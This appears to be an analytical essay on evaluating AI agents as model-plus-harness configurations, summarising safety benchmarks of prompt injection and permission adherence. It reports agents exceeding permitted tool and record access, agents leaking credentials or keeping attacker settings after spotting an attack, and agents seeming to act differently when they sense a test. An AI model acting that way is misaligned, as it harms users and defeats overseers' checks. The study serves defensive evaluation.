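# Evaluating, Disclosing and Certifying AI Agents as Model and Harness Together

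## Models, harnesses and deployed configurations

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and other software, called a harness, carries them out. The language model is a trained network that takes in text and returns text. On its own, it cannot open a web page, run a program or save a note for later. The harness makes these things possible by supplying the model with instructions, tools, memory and limits. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two well-known harnesses for programming. Anyone using Claude Code is running both a model and a harness.

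*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the classical definition of an agent, which predates language models: an agent perceives an environment, keeps track of a task, decides, acts, and adjusts to the results. A single call to a language model doesn't meet this definition, because it returns text without changing the environment. The paper therefore represents a language-model agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model (or several models, if the system divides the work among them) and H is the harness.

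Many papers use "scaffold" to mean all of H. Others distinguish the scaffold from the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the scaffold as what the model works from (instructions, tools, format) and the harness as what makes the agent run. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because a running harness keeps reassembling the instructions and tool lists. Below, "harness" means the whole layer.

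### The agent loop

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses a browser-based research agent as its example. Suppose a user asks such an agent what year a city began charging cars to enter its centre.

The harness first builds a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools with descriptions, and the user's question, and sends it to the model. The model returns text that is either a final answer or a tool request, in this case for a web search with certain keywords. No search has happened yet, because the model has only produced text describing one. The harness reads the request, checks it against its rules, runs the search, adds the results to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This time the model returns a request to open the second result, so the harness fetches the page and appends that too. The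 cycle of prompt, model call, action and observation repeats until the model returns a message without a tool request, which is then shown to the user.

Bolin (2026), who helps to build Codex at OpenAI, describes the same cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness stores the agent's memory of the job, and Codex resends the entire history to the model with every request. One turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the history may outgrow the context window, the largest amount of text the model can handle in one call. When the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction, and the model then works from what that version kept.

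When Codex sends a request, OpenAI's server fixes the order of the first few items in the prompt and supplies the text of the system message, which ranks above every other instruction. Part of the model's input therefore comes from neither the user nor the harness on the user's machine.

### The eight components of a harness

Gertler and colleagues define the harness as the software layer between the model and its environment. They divide it into eight components and propose a record with a field for each.

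| Component | What it governs | In the research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent splits up the task, orders the steps and stops | Makes a search plan, compares sources in stages, stops when it has answered the question |
| Context and memory | What the model has in front of it on each call, and what carries over | The question, retrieved pages and working notes; a source list that lasts the session |
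| Tools and action interfaces | Which actions exist, and how the model's text becomes an action | Search, open a page, extract text from a PDF, write notes |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | Prefer primary sources, record addresses, keep quotations apart from summaries, flag conflicts |
| Sandboxing | Technical limits on files, network and processes | Reaches certain domains and one project folder; cannot execute downloaded files |
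| Permissions | Which actions run automatically, wait for approval or are off limits | Searching and reading run automatically; signing in, uploading a file or submitting a form waits for the user |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the output, and records of the run | Checks that cited pages support the claims; logs searches, page visits and tool calls |
| Runtime and lifecycle | Saving, retrying, time limits | Saves after each stage, retries failed pages, stops at a time or loop limit |

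Each component on this list had to recur across systems, have its own mechanism or its own way of failing, and plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost. The list comes from work on coding agents, and Gertler and colleagues call its use elsewhere a hypothesis. The browser agent illustrates the components but does not test them. Guo and colleagues instead divide the harness into six parts (observation, context, control, action, state, and verification with governance), with no separate entry for sandboxing or permissions. The longer list is more useful for safety questions because some components that look alike fail in different ways.

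Operational knowledge and context both reach the model as text, but they can fail separately. The research agent can have all the right pages and still stall because it has no procedure for weighing them, or it can follow its procedures exactly and go wrong because a page is out of date. Operational knowledge also differs from an enforced rule. The model may or may not comply with a standing instruction such as "never upload files", but a permission rule that blocks uploads works whatever text the model produces, provided that every upload passes through it.

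Sandboxing and permissions are the easiest pair to confuse, since both restrict what the agent does. OpenAI's documentation for Codex separates them. The sandbox mode sets what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask. Suppose the research agent overwrites notes that its user left in the project folder last month. The sandbox worked, because the agent never left the folder, but the permissions should have required approval before the agent overwrote the notes. Now suppose a malicious page exploits a bug in the browser and starts a process outside the sandbox. Even a very strict approval policy will not help, because that process never goes through the approval check.

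The two controls interact when a task needs something beyond the sandbox. Codex then turns to the approval flow, as OpenAI explains, so a user who approves too quickly can let the agent past a technically sound boundary. The tools a sandbox covers should also be stated, because an agent may run some tools inside it and others outside. At the time of Bolin's account, the Codex sandbox covered only Codex's own shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine. Tools that a user connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools to agents, had to enforce their own limits.

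### What belongs to the configuration

A configuration is one exact model version in one exact harness version, together with its settings, tools, permissions and safeguards. A deployed configuration is one that real users run. This definition clearly includes or excludes most parts of an agent, but a few are borderline.

The codebase that a coding agent edits is part of the target environment, which Gertler and colleagues exclude from the harness. The same applies to the web pages that the research agent works on, since one configuration can work on any number of them. A tester still has to record the environment, because a result on easy material may not hold on hard material. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has separate glossary entries for harness and environment, though it uses "configuration" more broadly, for the tested system and the evaluation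 conditions together. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness itself more broadly, to include the filesystem, the browser and even the choice of model. Including the browser is reasonable because the agent's builder supplies it, but the page open in it belongs to the environment.

Programmers who use coding agents often keep a project instruction file with their code, under a name such as CLAUDE.md. It might tell the agent to run certain tests or never to touch a certain folder. Although the file sits in the same directory as everything the agent edits, the harness loads it into the prompt as an instruction. Codex gathers such instructions from several places and puts the more specific ones later. The file is therefore operational knowledge and belongs to the configuration, not the codebase, even though the harness's developer never sees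 it. If the research agent opened a web page containing the same sentence, that sentence would belong to the environment, because it would arrive as an observation and nobody set it up as an instruction. Two customers with the same product and the same model version therefore run different configurations as soon as one of them writes such a file, and some agents can rewrite the file themselves.

A safety filter run by the model's provider is harder to assign to either the model or the harness. Many harnesses reach their model through an API, an interface for sending requests to the company that hosts the model. Anthropic screens these requests with classifiers, which it describes as smaller, automated AI systems that detect when a user asks for restricted work, in biology for instance, or when the model produces harmful output. The classifiers are not in the model's weights, and the harness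 builder does not write them. Anthropic also distinguishes a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, but the harness receives the same "refusal" signal for both and must check another field to identify the classifier.

A developer can set the API to retry a blocked request on a different model, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, and the response then includes the name of the model that answered. Otherwise, the developer gets the refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, switching models is on by default, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, and the classifiers check everything that goes into the model, including search results and files. A research agent on Claude Opus 5.5 could therefore trigger a classifier by opening a page on virology, even if nothing the user wrote would trigger it, and finish the job on the less capable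 Claude Opus 5. After a switch on the API, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour.

The filter is part of the configuration, as a safeguard, and so is the fallback setting. Two agents with the same weights and harness code can respond differently to the same request if only one is behind the filter. OpenAI's playbook similarly divides a tested system into the model, its reasoning setting, its tool access, the harness and the safeguards. If the agent can fall back to another model, the description of the configuration has to cover both models.

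In the remaining case, a model learned to act inside its own harness. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, then train it further, and for agents they often do this further training with the harness in place. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who says that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness", so that tool use and compaction become part of how the model learns to operate. OpenAI therefore advises people who build other harnesses for GPT-5.3-Codex to start from its own Codex prompt and adopt its tools.

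Mu and Shen (2026) express this mathematically in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*. They study the policy, the probabilities a model gives to each possible action, under training that rewards success and penalises drift from a reference model. For the best policy under such training, the log odds between two actions show how strongly the harness favoured one over the other, so a trained model's weights encode its harness's preferences.

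The weights still count as part of the model. An exact version identifier specifies them, and they stay the same when someone moves the model into another harness. That move creates a new configuration. If the agent then does worse, the new harness may offer less, or this particular model may use it badly because it learned under another one. Mu and Shen treat these two effects as separate quantities. A bare-model test, which sends prompts straight to the model and scores the replies, uses no harness, but its results may still reflect the harness the model was trained under.

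### Product harnesses and evaluation harnesses

Testers also call their own software a "harness", which causes confusion. A product harness such as Claude Code runs an agent for users, while an evaluation harness tests the agent. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an evaluation harness provides instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records the steps, grades the outputs and adds up the results. For the research agent, it might give the agent a hundred questions with known answers, start each in a clean browser and check the agent's answers against the known ones.

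An evaluation harness can start the product harness, which then calls the model as it would for a customer. The tester may instead leave out the product harness and run the model in a simple loop written for the test. The score then describes the model in that loop, a configuration that perhaps no customer runs. Some evaluation harnesses don't run an agent. The harness for SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects, takes finished patches and runs the projects' tests on them. A tester who names only "the harness" may therefore have identified the scoring software but not the software that ran the agent. Anthropic says that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model working together.

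### Which claims need the configuration

Evaluation means running a system on chosen tasks and scoring what happens. Disclosure means telling people outside the developer what the system consists of and how it performed. Certification is a statement by a body other than the developer that a named system met stated requirements, within a stated scope and period. A developer can evaluate an agent without disclosing anything about it, or publish a full description of an agent that nobody has tested.

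All of them need a name for the thing in question, and the usual name is the model's. For which claims should people test and name the configuration instead of the model?

Some claims seem obviously to be about either the model or the harness. "The research agent never submits a form without the user's approval" is about a permission rule, so it makes no sense as a claim about the model alone. "The model can explain how a certain virus spreads" seems to be about what the weights contain. Many claims are harder to place, such as "the agent ignores instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page". This could be true because of the model's training, the way the harness marks outside text, or a filter at the provider. A permission rule could also block the damage when the agent follows the hidden instructions, though the claim would still be false.

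Reporting a result under the model's name means assuming that what testers saw in one harness, or in none, holds in all the others. Reporting it under the configuration's name requires assuming much less, but strictly speaking, the result no longer applies once a customer adds one line to an instruction file, and no one can test every combination that customers put together.

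## Does safety belong to the model or to the model and harness together?

A claim about deployed behaviour has to name the model and the harness together if three premises hold: safety results change when the harness changes and the model stays fixed, that change differs between models, and users and regulators care how the deployed agent behaves.

The second premise is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it. Suppose a harness added ten points to every model's attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker gets what they wanted. The model's developer could publish the model's rate, the harness's builder could publish the ten-point correction, and a customer could add the two without anyone testing the pair. This method fails if the size of the correction depends on the model.

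The view that safety does not belong to the model alone is older than most of the evidence for it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, cites a 2024 essay called "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" and says that red-teaming (simulated attacks) has to cover an agent's decisions over whole exchanges as well as harmful text. Testing the premises requires a grid of several models, each run in several harnesses. A few groups published such grids in 2026.

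### The same model in three harnesses

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 128 sandboxed cases, provides the most useful grid for safety. In each case, the agent's owner sends three messages about an ordinary job, and the agent encounters an attacker's instruction in untrusted material while doing it. One case asks the agent to set up a search index and summarise three policy topics. The settings file supplied with the job specifies a plain-text access token and sharing across the whole workspace. Safe and unsafe agents both write the summary, but an unsafe agent also puts one of the attacker's values into the configuration.

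The cases cover six phases of a harness's work.

| Phase | Cases | Where the attacker's instruction sits | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness configuration | 22 | Setup guides, templates, manifests | Exposed secrets, weaker policies |
| Capability extension | 22 | Descriptions of plugins and packages | A malicious or over-privileged plugin |
| Runtime operation | 21 | Emails, web pages, documents, tool output | Leaked data, unauthorised tool use |
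| State persistence | 21 | Profiles, notes, synchronised records | False memories or policies that last |
| Action control | 21 | Tickets, messages, operational records | A payment or deletion with the wrong target |
| Incident recovery | 21 | Logs, hold notices, recovery records | A clean-up that leaves the attacker's access in place |

Bai and colleagues tested 14 configurations: four models in each of three harnesses (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes), and two more models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in OpenClaw only. Each configuration went through every case three times from a fresh start, for a nominal 384 runs per configuration. Attack success ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%, while the share of runs in which the agent finished the owner's job stayed between 75.0% and 97.6%, so an agent that gets its work done can still be very unsafe.

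These are the attack success rates, in percent, for the four models that ran in all three harnesses. The means are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Mean | 55.2 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 43.5 |

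GLM-5.2 scores 54.7% in OpenClaw and 12.6% in Nanobot (lower is safer). It still finished 92.9% of the jobs in Nanobot, against 95.3% in OpenClaw, so it didn't become safer by doing less. In one case it released newly rotated credentials in OpenClaw but refused the same request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suspect that the harnesses present sources and authorisations differently, though they note that individual runs can't establish a cause.

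According to an appendix to the paper, OpenClaw ran at its lowest thinking setting, while other inference settings stayed at the providers' defaults. Some of GLM-5.2's improvement could therefore come from more thinking rather than from Nanobot's software. The thinking setting is part of the configuration, so the two numbers still show that one model can be over four times less safe in one configuration than in another, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the harness.

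Nanobot and Hermes don't have this problem, and the first premise holds for them too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attack success rate rises from 37.3% in Nanobot to 65.4% in Hermes. It left 20% of its runs unfinished in Nanobot, so some of its apparent safety there may be failure to complete the job. But even if every unfinished run had ended in a successful attack, the Nanobot rate would be at most 57.3%, about eight points below the Hermes rate.

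GPT-5.4 judged all the runs, using the transcript, the tool calls and the changes to files and mock services. In a sample of 360 runs, it agreed with fixed rules 89.7% of the time on whether the attack had succeeded. An error rate of one in ten could shift a figure by several points, so the difference between 26.8% and 31.2% deserves little weight. Such errors can't explain a gap of 42 points unless the judge made very different mistakes on the two harnesses.

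Whole harnesses differ in dozens of ways, so a cleaner test of the first premise would change only one thing. Chen and colleagues ran such a test in August 2026 for their benchmark REDAgentBench, according to a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog about Codex, *REDAgentBench* (2026). They replayed cases in which an agent had already done something harmful, this time with extra text in the context. A reminder of the specific policy that applied cut harmful actions by 74 percentage points, while neutral text made no meaningful difference. The neutral text was a needed control, because cases picked for having gone wrong will sometimes go right on a second try anyway. The post also says that the reminder prevented 368 of 434 harmful actions, which would be 85%, so the exact size of the effect is unclear. The effect is large by either figure, and adding text to the model's context is something a harness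 does.

The rest of REDAgentBench shows a smaller effect. It tested six models under Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw on 1,661 cases across workspace, email, browser, banking and external files, and the average attack success rate was 65.69%. It gives rates by harness for only one model, Qwen-plus, which took harmful actions in 69.9% of cases under Hermes and 61.1% under Codex. The post lists OpenClaw at 66.6%, but that figure is doubtful because the count beside it, 1,001 harmful runs, is 60.3% of 1,661. With this many cases, the nine-point difference between Hermes and Codex is unlikely to be due to chance, but Qwen-plus was unsafe under both.

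### How much is the model and how much is the harness?

The HarnessRisk grid allows a more exact answer. Each cell can be written as a sum of four parts:

attack success = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The overall mean is 43.5%. A model's effect is its row mean minus 43.5, which is −13.2 points for GLM-5.2. A harness's effect is its column mean minus 43.5, which is +11.7 points for OpenClaw. If the two effects only added, the rate for GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw would be 43.5 − 13.2 + 11.7 = 42.0%. The actual rate is 54.7%, and the extra 12.7 points are the interaction. For GLM-5.2 in Nanobot, the same sum gives 19.8%, but the actual rate is 12.6%, so the interaction is −7.2 points.

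Each source's share of the variance is its average squared effect over the grid, divided by the total. The average is 295 squared percentage points for the model, 83 for the harness and 69 for the interaction, for a total of 448. The model therefore accounts for 66.0% of the variance, the harness for 18.5% and the interaction for 15.5%.

The interaction is what remains after subtracting the other parts, so it includes chance. Judging by the published variation between the three runs, chance accounts for roughly 0.4 of the 15.5 percentage points. This estimate doesn't include chance differences from using these 128 cases rather than others, or any bias in the judge.

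On this grid, the model matters most for safety, by a wide margin. MiniMax M3 is safer than Kimi K2.6 in all three harnesses, so a person choosing between the two doesn't need to know which of those harnesses will be used.

This is good evidence that knowing the model helps predict safety. It doesn't justify reporting safety under the model's name alone, because the safest model on the HarnessRisk grid depends on the harness. GLM-5.2 is safest in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 is safest in OpenClaw and Hermes.

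Because of the thinking setting, we can also repeat the calculation without OpenClaw. The model's share then rises to 82.4%, the harness's falls to 5.4% and the interaction accounts for 12.2%. Moving from Nanobot to Hermes makes these agents about nine points less safe on average, but that average is almost no use to someone with a particular model, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 28 points worse and MiniMax M3 gets 12 points better. The safest model still changes when OpenClaw is left out, because that change happens between Nanobot and Hermes.

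GLM-5.2 leads by 14.2 points in Nanobot and trails by 9.0 in Hermes. Repeated runs of the same cases vary too little to explain either gap, but it is less certain that 128 new cases would give the same order. If we count each case only once, as if its three repeats added no information, the gaps are about 2.9 and 1.8 standard errors, so the Nanobot gap looks solid and the Hermes gap probable. This estimate is cautious because it also ignores that both models faced the same cases.

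### Does a change of harness affect every model alike?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M3 moved in opposite directions, which is decent evidence for the second premise. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* describes a more direct test, in which the security company Lasso ran several models in the same two harnesses, Claude Agent SDK and deepagents. Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same attack success rate in both. Kimi K2.6 went from about 1% in Claude Agent SDK to about 24% in deepagents, with the same prompt and tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar overall rates in both, but attackers found it easier to extract the system prompt in one harness and to get harmful content in the other.

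Lasso has a commercial interest in showing that agents need testing, so its numbers deserve some caution. In HarnessRisk, Kimi K2.6 is the model of the four that best fits a simple sum of model and harness effects, which predicts all three of its rates to within two points. Comparing the two sets of results suggests that a model's sensitivity to the harness depends on which harnesses and attacks are in the test. If so, evaluators can't identify a few generally sensitive models and test only those in every harness.

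HarnessAudit, a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) published in May, tests whether agents stay within set limits, mostly in runs with no attacker. Its 210 tasks, in eight domains including finance and healthcare, are benign requests with limits on which tools an agent may use, which records it may open and what it may tell other agents. Most of the tests use teams of agents, with an average of 4.6 members per task. The benchmark records every tool call, access and message in logs the agents can't see, then checks them against fixed rules for violations. It gives a safety adherence score from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

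Liu and colleagues tested seven models in OpenClaw, and three of those again in their own vendors' harnesses.

| Model | Safety in OpenClaw | Safety in vendor's harness | Completion in OpenClaw | Completion in vendor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 (Claude Code) | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.53 (Claude Code) | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 (Codex) | 0.66 | 0.76 |

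All three models completed more of their tasks in their vendors' own harnesses than in OpenClaw, but only the Claude models became safer. GPT-5.4 was the safest of the three in OpenClaw and the least safe when each ran in its vendor's harness. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions in Codex, OpenAI's harness, since violations accumulate as a run gets longer.

Claude Code and Codex are different harnesses, so this result doesn't show that the same harness affects models differently. GPT-5.4 might have improved in Claude Code as well. Only the two Claude models were tested in the same harness, and they moved in the same direction by fairly similar amounts. HarnessAudit is therefore good evidence for the first premise and weak evidence for the second, though it makes the right comparison for someone choosing between Codex and Claude Code as products.

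The model matters more in HarnessAudit too. Safety adherence in OpenClaw ranged from 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a bigger spread than any of the three harness changes produced. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the best overall score, which is safety adherence multiplied by a weighted mix of task completion, valid actions and stability under disturbances. That score is 0.41 in the results table, but the paper's text gives the best score as 0.32.

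Adherence also differed with orchestration, which is one part of the harness. It was 0.91 for tools and 0.85 for resources with a single agent, but 0.64 and 0.63 with a team. Splitting a job among several agents creates more occasions for one of them to open something it shouldn't.

None of these studies can show exactly why a given pair failed. One way to find out is to stop a run at a chosen point and continue it from there with a different model or harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) centers on matched replays of this kind, run on six benchmarks that include software repair, terminal work and office workflows lasting several days.

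### A grid where the harness matters more

Research on capability suggests almost the opposite. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, with models of comparable ability, the harness often affects performance more than the model does. They reason that a model remembers only what the harness gives it from earlier steps, and can't recover from a mistake unless the harness shows it the mistake. A better model makes fewer mistakes but has the same limitation.

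They tested this with three models and three harnesses on 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness keeps adding to the history, never retries a failed tool call and checks nothing. The improved one compresses the history, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failed calls. The full one adds self-checks, loop detection and rollback to an earlier state. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

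| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

For each model, Zhang and colleagues calculate the variance of its scores across harnesses, and for each harness the variance across models. The first averages 18.48 squared percentage points and the second 2.37, so harness variance is 7.8 times model variance. The same ratio for the HarnessRisk grid is 0.42. Each of these variances contains the interaction, so the ratio doesn't cleanly separate model from harness. The four-part sum does:

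| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, attack success, three harnesses | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Bai and colleagues, without OpenClaw | 82.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, tasks solved | 2.9% | 87.6% | 9.5% |

These grids can't show that safety depends on the model and capability on the harness, because the researchers' choices drive the result. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were close together on a public coding leaderboard, where they scored 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and designed the harnesses to range from bare to well equipped. That design makes small differences between models and large differences between harnesses likely. Replacing one of the models with a much weaker one would sharply reduce the ratio. The paper limits its claim to comparable models on long tasks and says the 7.8 ratio isn't universal. The models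 in HarnessRisk, by contrast, turned out to be very far apart.

The shares of variance attributed to the model and the harness depend on which models and harnesses were tested. Someone choosing among three similar models should expect the harness to matter a lot, but the model will probably matter more if the choice includes every model on the market.

Zhang and colleagues also report that two models swap places in six of nine possible cases, which come from pairing three pairs of models with three pairs of harnesses. These reversals are weaker evidence for interaction than they sound, because the gaps involved are tiny. In all six, the smaller of the two leads (one under each harness) is 2.5 points or less, and in three it is half a point.

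On 100 tasks, a lead of 2.5 points is two or three tasks per run. Even under the most favourable assumption, that the two models differed only on those tasks, chance alone would give all three to the same model one time in four. The standard error of a single score near 58% on 100 tasks is about five points, as large as the biggest gap between any two models in the grid. The first run has only three clear reversals, because two of the pairs are tied in one of the harnesses. The six reversals therefore don't exceed sampling error, and the switch between GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 in HarnessRisk is much better evidence that rankings depend on the harness.

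The evidence for the harness effect is stronger. In both runs, all three models solved 8 to 14 more tasks with the full harness than with the minimal one. Public leaderboards show even larger gaps, such as GPT-5 solving 46% of a set of repairs in one harness and 12% in another, though different teams built those harnesses with different budgets. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that benchmark scores should be reported with the harness, tools and resource budget used to produce them. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" for reporting these details. They also show that a grid needn't be expensive, since model fees for all nine cells came to about $216.

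None of this transfers directly to safety. A harness that helps an agent finish more work may also give it more chances to do harm, as Codex did with GPT-5.4.

### Noticing a risk and acting on it

HarnessRisk separately measures whether the agent recognises an attack, an ability one might hope belongs to the model. A run counts as a detection if the agent explicitly says that some specific content is malicious, suspicious or untrusted. Refusing without an explanation doesn't count.

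Detection also varies with the harness. GLM-5.2 detected the attack in 99.7% of runs in Nanobot, 92.2% in OpenClaw and 61.9% in Hermes. Kimi K2.6 detected it in 61.0%, 43.2% and 11.7%, respectively. Part of this variation may reflect how much of the model's reasoning the judge can see, which Bai and colleagues warn differs between harnesses.

More worryingly, agents often detected an attack but didn't stop it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 detected the attack in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7% of runs. Since the agent missed the attack in only 7.8% of runs, it must have pointed out the problem in at least 46.9% of runs where the attack still succeeded, measured as a share of all runs. The same calculation gives at least 29.1% for MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw, which had 97.9% detection and 31.2% attack success. In the recovery cases, agents would identify a contaminated setting and write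 a report about it, but leave the attacker's token in place.

Across the 12 shared configurations, those that detect more tend to have lower attack success (correlation −0.71). The relationship is no longer statistically significant once Bai and colleagues account for the model and harness, but 12 data points are too few to settle the question.

*REDAgentBench* reports a much smaller gap, with 17.92% of confirmed harmful actions coming after the agent had stated the applicable rule and 5.48% after it had said outright that the action was still prohibited. For GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, the HarnessRisk figures imply at least 86%. The definitions probably explain most of the difference. HarnessRisk counts a warning at any point in a run, including after the damage, while REDAgentBench requires the agent to state the rule first. An agent that notices the harm too late has a different problem from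 one that knows the rule and breaks it. A published "detection rate" is hard to use unless the paper specifies which of the two it counts.

The gap between recognizing a threat and blocking the action is another reason to name the harness as well as the model. A warning only prevents harm if the model acts on it in its next step or a permission rule in the harness blocks the action. Testing whether a model can recognize a suspicious document does not show whether either would happen.

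### From the sandbox to real use

The third premise, that users and regulators care about the deployed agent, is more a description of what they want to know than an empirical claim. Government testers at least act as if it were true. Singapore's AI safety institute worked with its Korean counterpart to test whether agents leak data in scenarios that mirror real deployments (Singapore AISI, 2026). None of the three agents was both fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. Agents often finished the task but opened information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people.

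Yet each institute ran the agents in its own harness, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting while another model plays the user. The scenarios resembled deployments, but probably no customer uses these harnesses. If the first two premises are right, an actual product built on the same models could produce quite different results.

The premise also has a limit when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. People will run the model in harnesses that don't exist yet, and a regulator may reasonably worry about that without being able to name a deployed configuration.

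Attack success rates from sandboxed tests don't measure how often a customer will be harmed, because every HarnessRisk case contains an attack and most real tasks don't. If, hypothetically, one real task in a thousand contained an attack, a success rate of 12.6% would mean harm in about 0.013% of tasks, and 54.7% would mean harm in about 0.055%. The ratio between the two configurations would stay the same.

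Real attackers also adapt, whereas the benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance. Someone attacking a particular product can keep trying until something works and then use only that, so the average over 128 cases matters less than the worst of them. An attacker would likely start with harness configuration, which had the highest average attack success in all three harnesses. The next step would depend on the target, since OpenClaw was also weak when installing extensions and controlling actions, and Nanobot when saving things to memory.

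Other omissions could make the test results too pessimistic. The owner in HarnessRisk sends three scripted messages, so nobody is watching who might stop the agent halfway. *REDAgentBench* also leaves out human approval. A product that asks the user before every payment might do much better than its benchmark score if the user reads each request before answering.

Safety results can also depend on how realistic the sandbox is. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) argues that services simulated by a language model are too simple and static, and that safety results can differ substantially from those in the real world. HarnessRisk avoids some of this by using mock services with real state that the judge can inspect. Benchmarks vary widely in realism. Those compared in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) use tools emulated by a language model, high-fidelity simulations,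 or mixtures of real and simulated tools. Singapore AISI also saw agents behave as though they knew they were in a simulation. This is the most difficult problem for comparisons, because a model that recognises tests more often could rank higher in the sandbox and lose its lead in real use.

These limits matter more for some claims than for others. A few well-run sandbox comparisons are enough to show that the harness can change a model's safety, and that its effect can differ between models. But a developer who tells a customer that attacks on a particular agent succeed 12.6% of the time needs evidence from that agent, running with its real permissions and users, while people are trying to break it.

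## When a test of the bare model still predicts the deployed agent

Bare-model tests are cheap to run, and many products use the same few models. If a model scored about the same with and without a harness, one test could cover every product that runs on it. The best evidence that this sometimes happens is in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), whose October 2026 revision compares 60,112 scored answers. Two of the three harnesses it tested hardly changed the average score, though Gringras still concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

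### Six models with and without a harness

Gringras gave six models the same 2,617 questions four times, once directly and once through each of three harnesses. He registered his hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. He also lists where he departed from the plan.

The questions came from four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people in a short passage, which a model might answer by relying on a stereotype. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the sycophancy questions, a user states opinions, and the safe answer is the one that doesn't just agree. XSTest/OR-Bench mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with some harmful ones, so a model loses points for refusing too much or too little. The first three are multiple-choice, and another language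 model judges the answers to the fourth.

One harness, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and calling simple tools. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate "worker" call, and combines the replies in a final call, the reducer.

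The models answered safely 75.9% of the time with direct access, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent harness and 68.6% in map-reduce.

Gringras used equivalence testing to decide whether the two small drops matter. When an ordinary significance test finds no difference, that is weak evidence that none exists, because a small or noisy study can miss a real one. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses in advance a margin within which differences are too small to matter. Two conditions count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference fits inside that margin. Gringras chose 2 percentage points, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. The interval runs from −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent harness, so both pass. Neither interval includes zero, so both harnesses probably make these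 models slightly less safe on average.

He also borrows the "number needed to harm" from medicine, where it means how many patients must be treated for one extra patient to be harmed. Here it means how many questions must go through a harness to produce one more unsafe answer than direct access would. It equals one divided by the difference in unsafe-answer rates, so it is about 14 (1/0.073) for map-reduce and 133 for ReAct. These numbers apply only to this mix of questions and are not forecasts for a product. For map-reduce, the number is 5 on TruthfulQA and 12 on BBQ.

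The type of harness explains 0.5% of the variance in the answers, while the benchmark explains 15.1%. This is a weak argument against testing harnesses, because the variance is between single answers, each either safe or unsafe, and most of it comes from individual questions and chance. The 0.5% includes the entire map-reduce loss. The model explains only 1.5% on the same measure, and few people would conclude that the choice of model is irrelevant to safety. Leaving the benchmarks aside, the shares explained by the model, the harness and their interaction are in a ratio of about three to one to one, not far from the split in HarnessRisk.

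### What the averages hide

The results for individual benchmarks differ from the pooled results. These are the changes from direct access, in percentage points, counting only questions with a scored answer in both conditions.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
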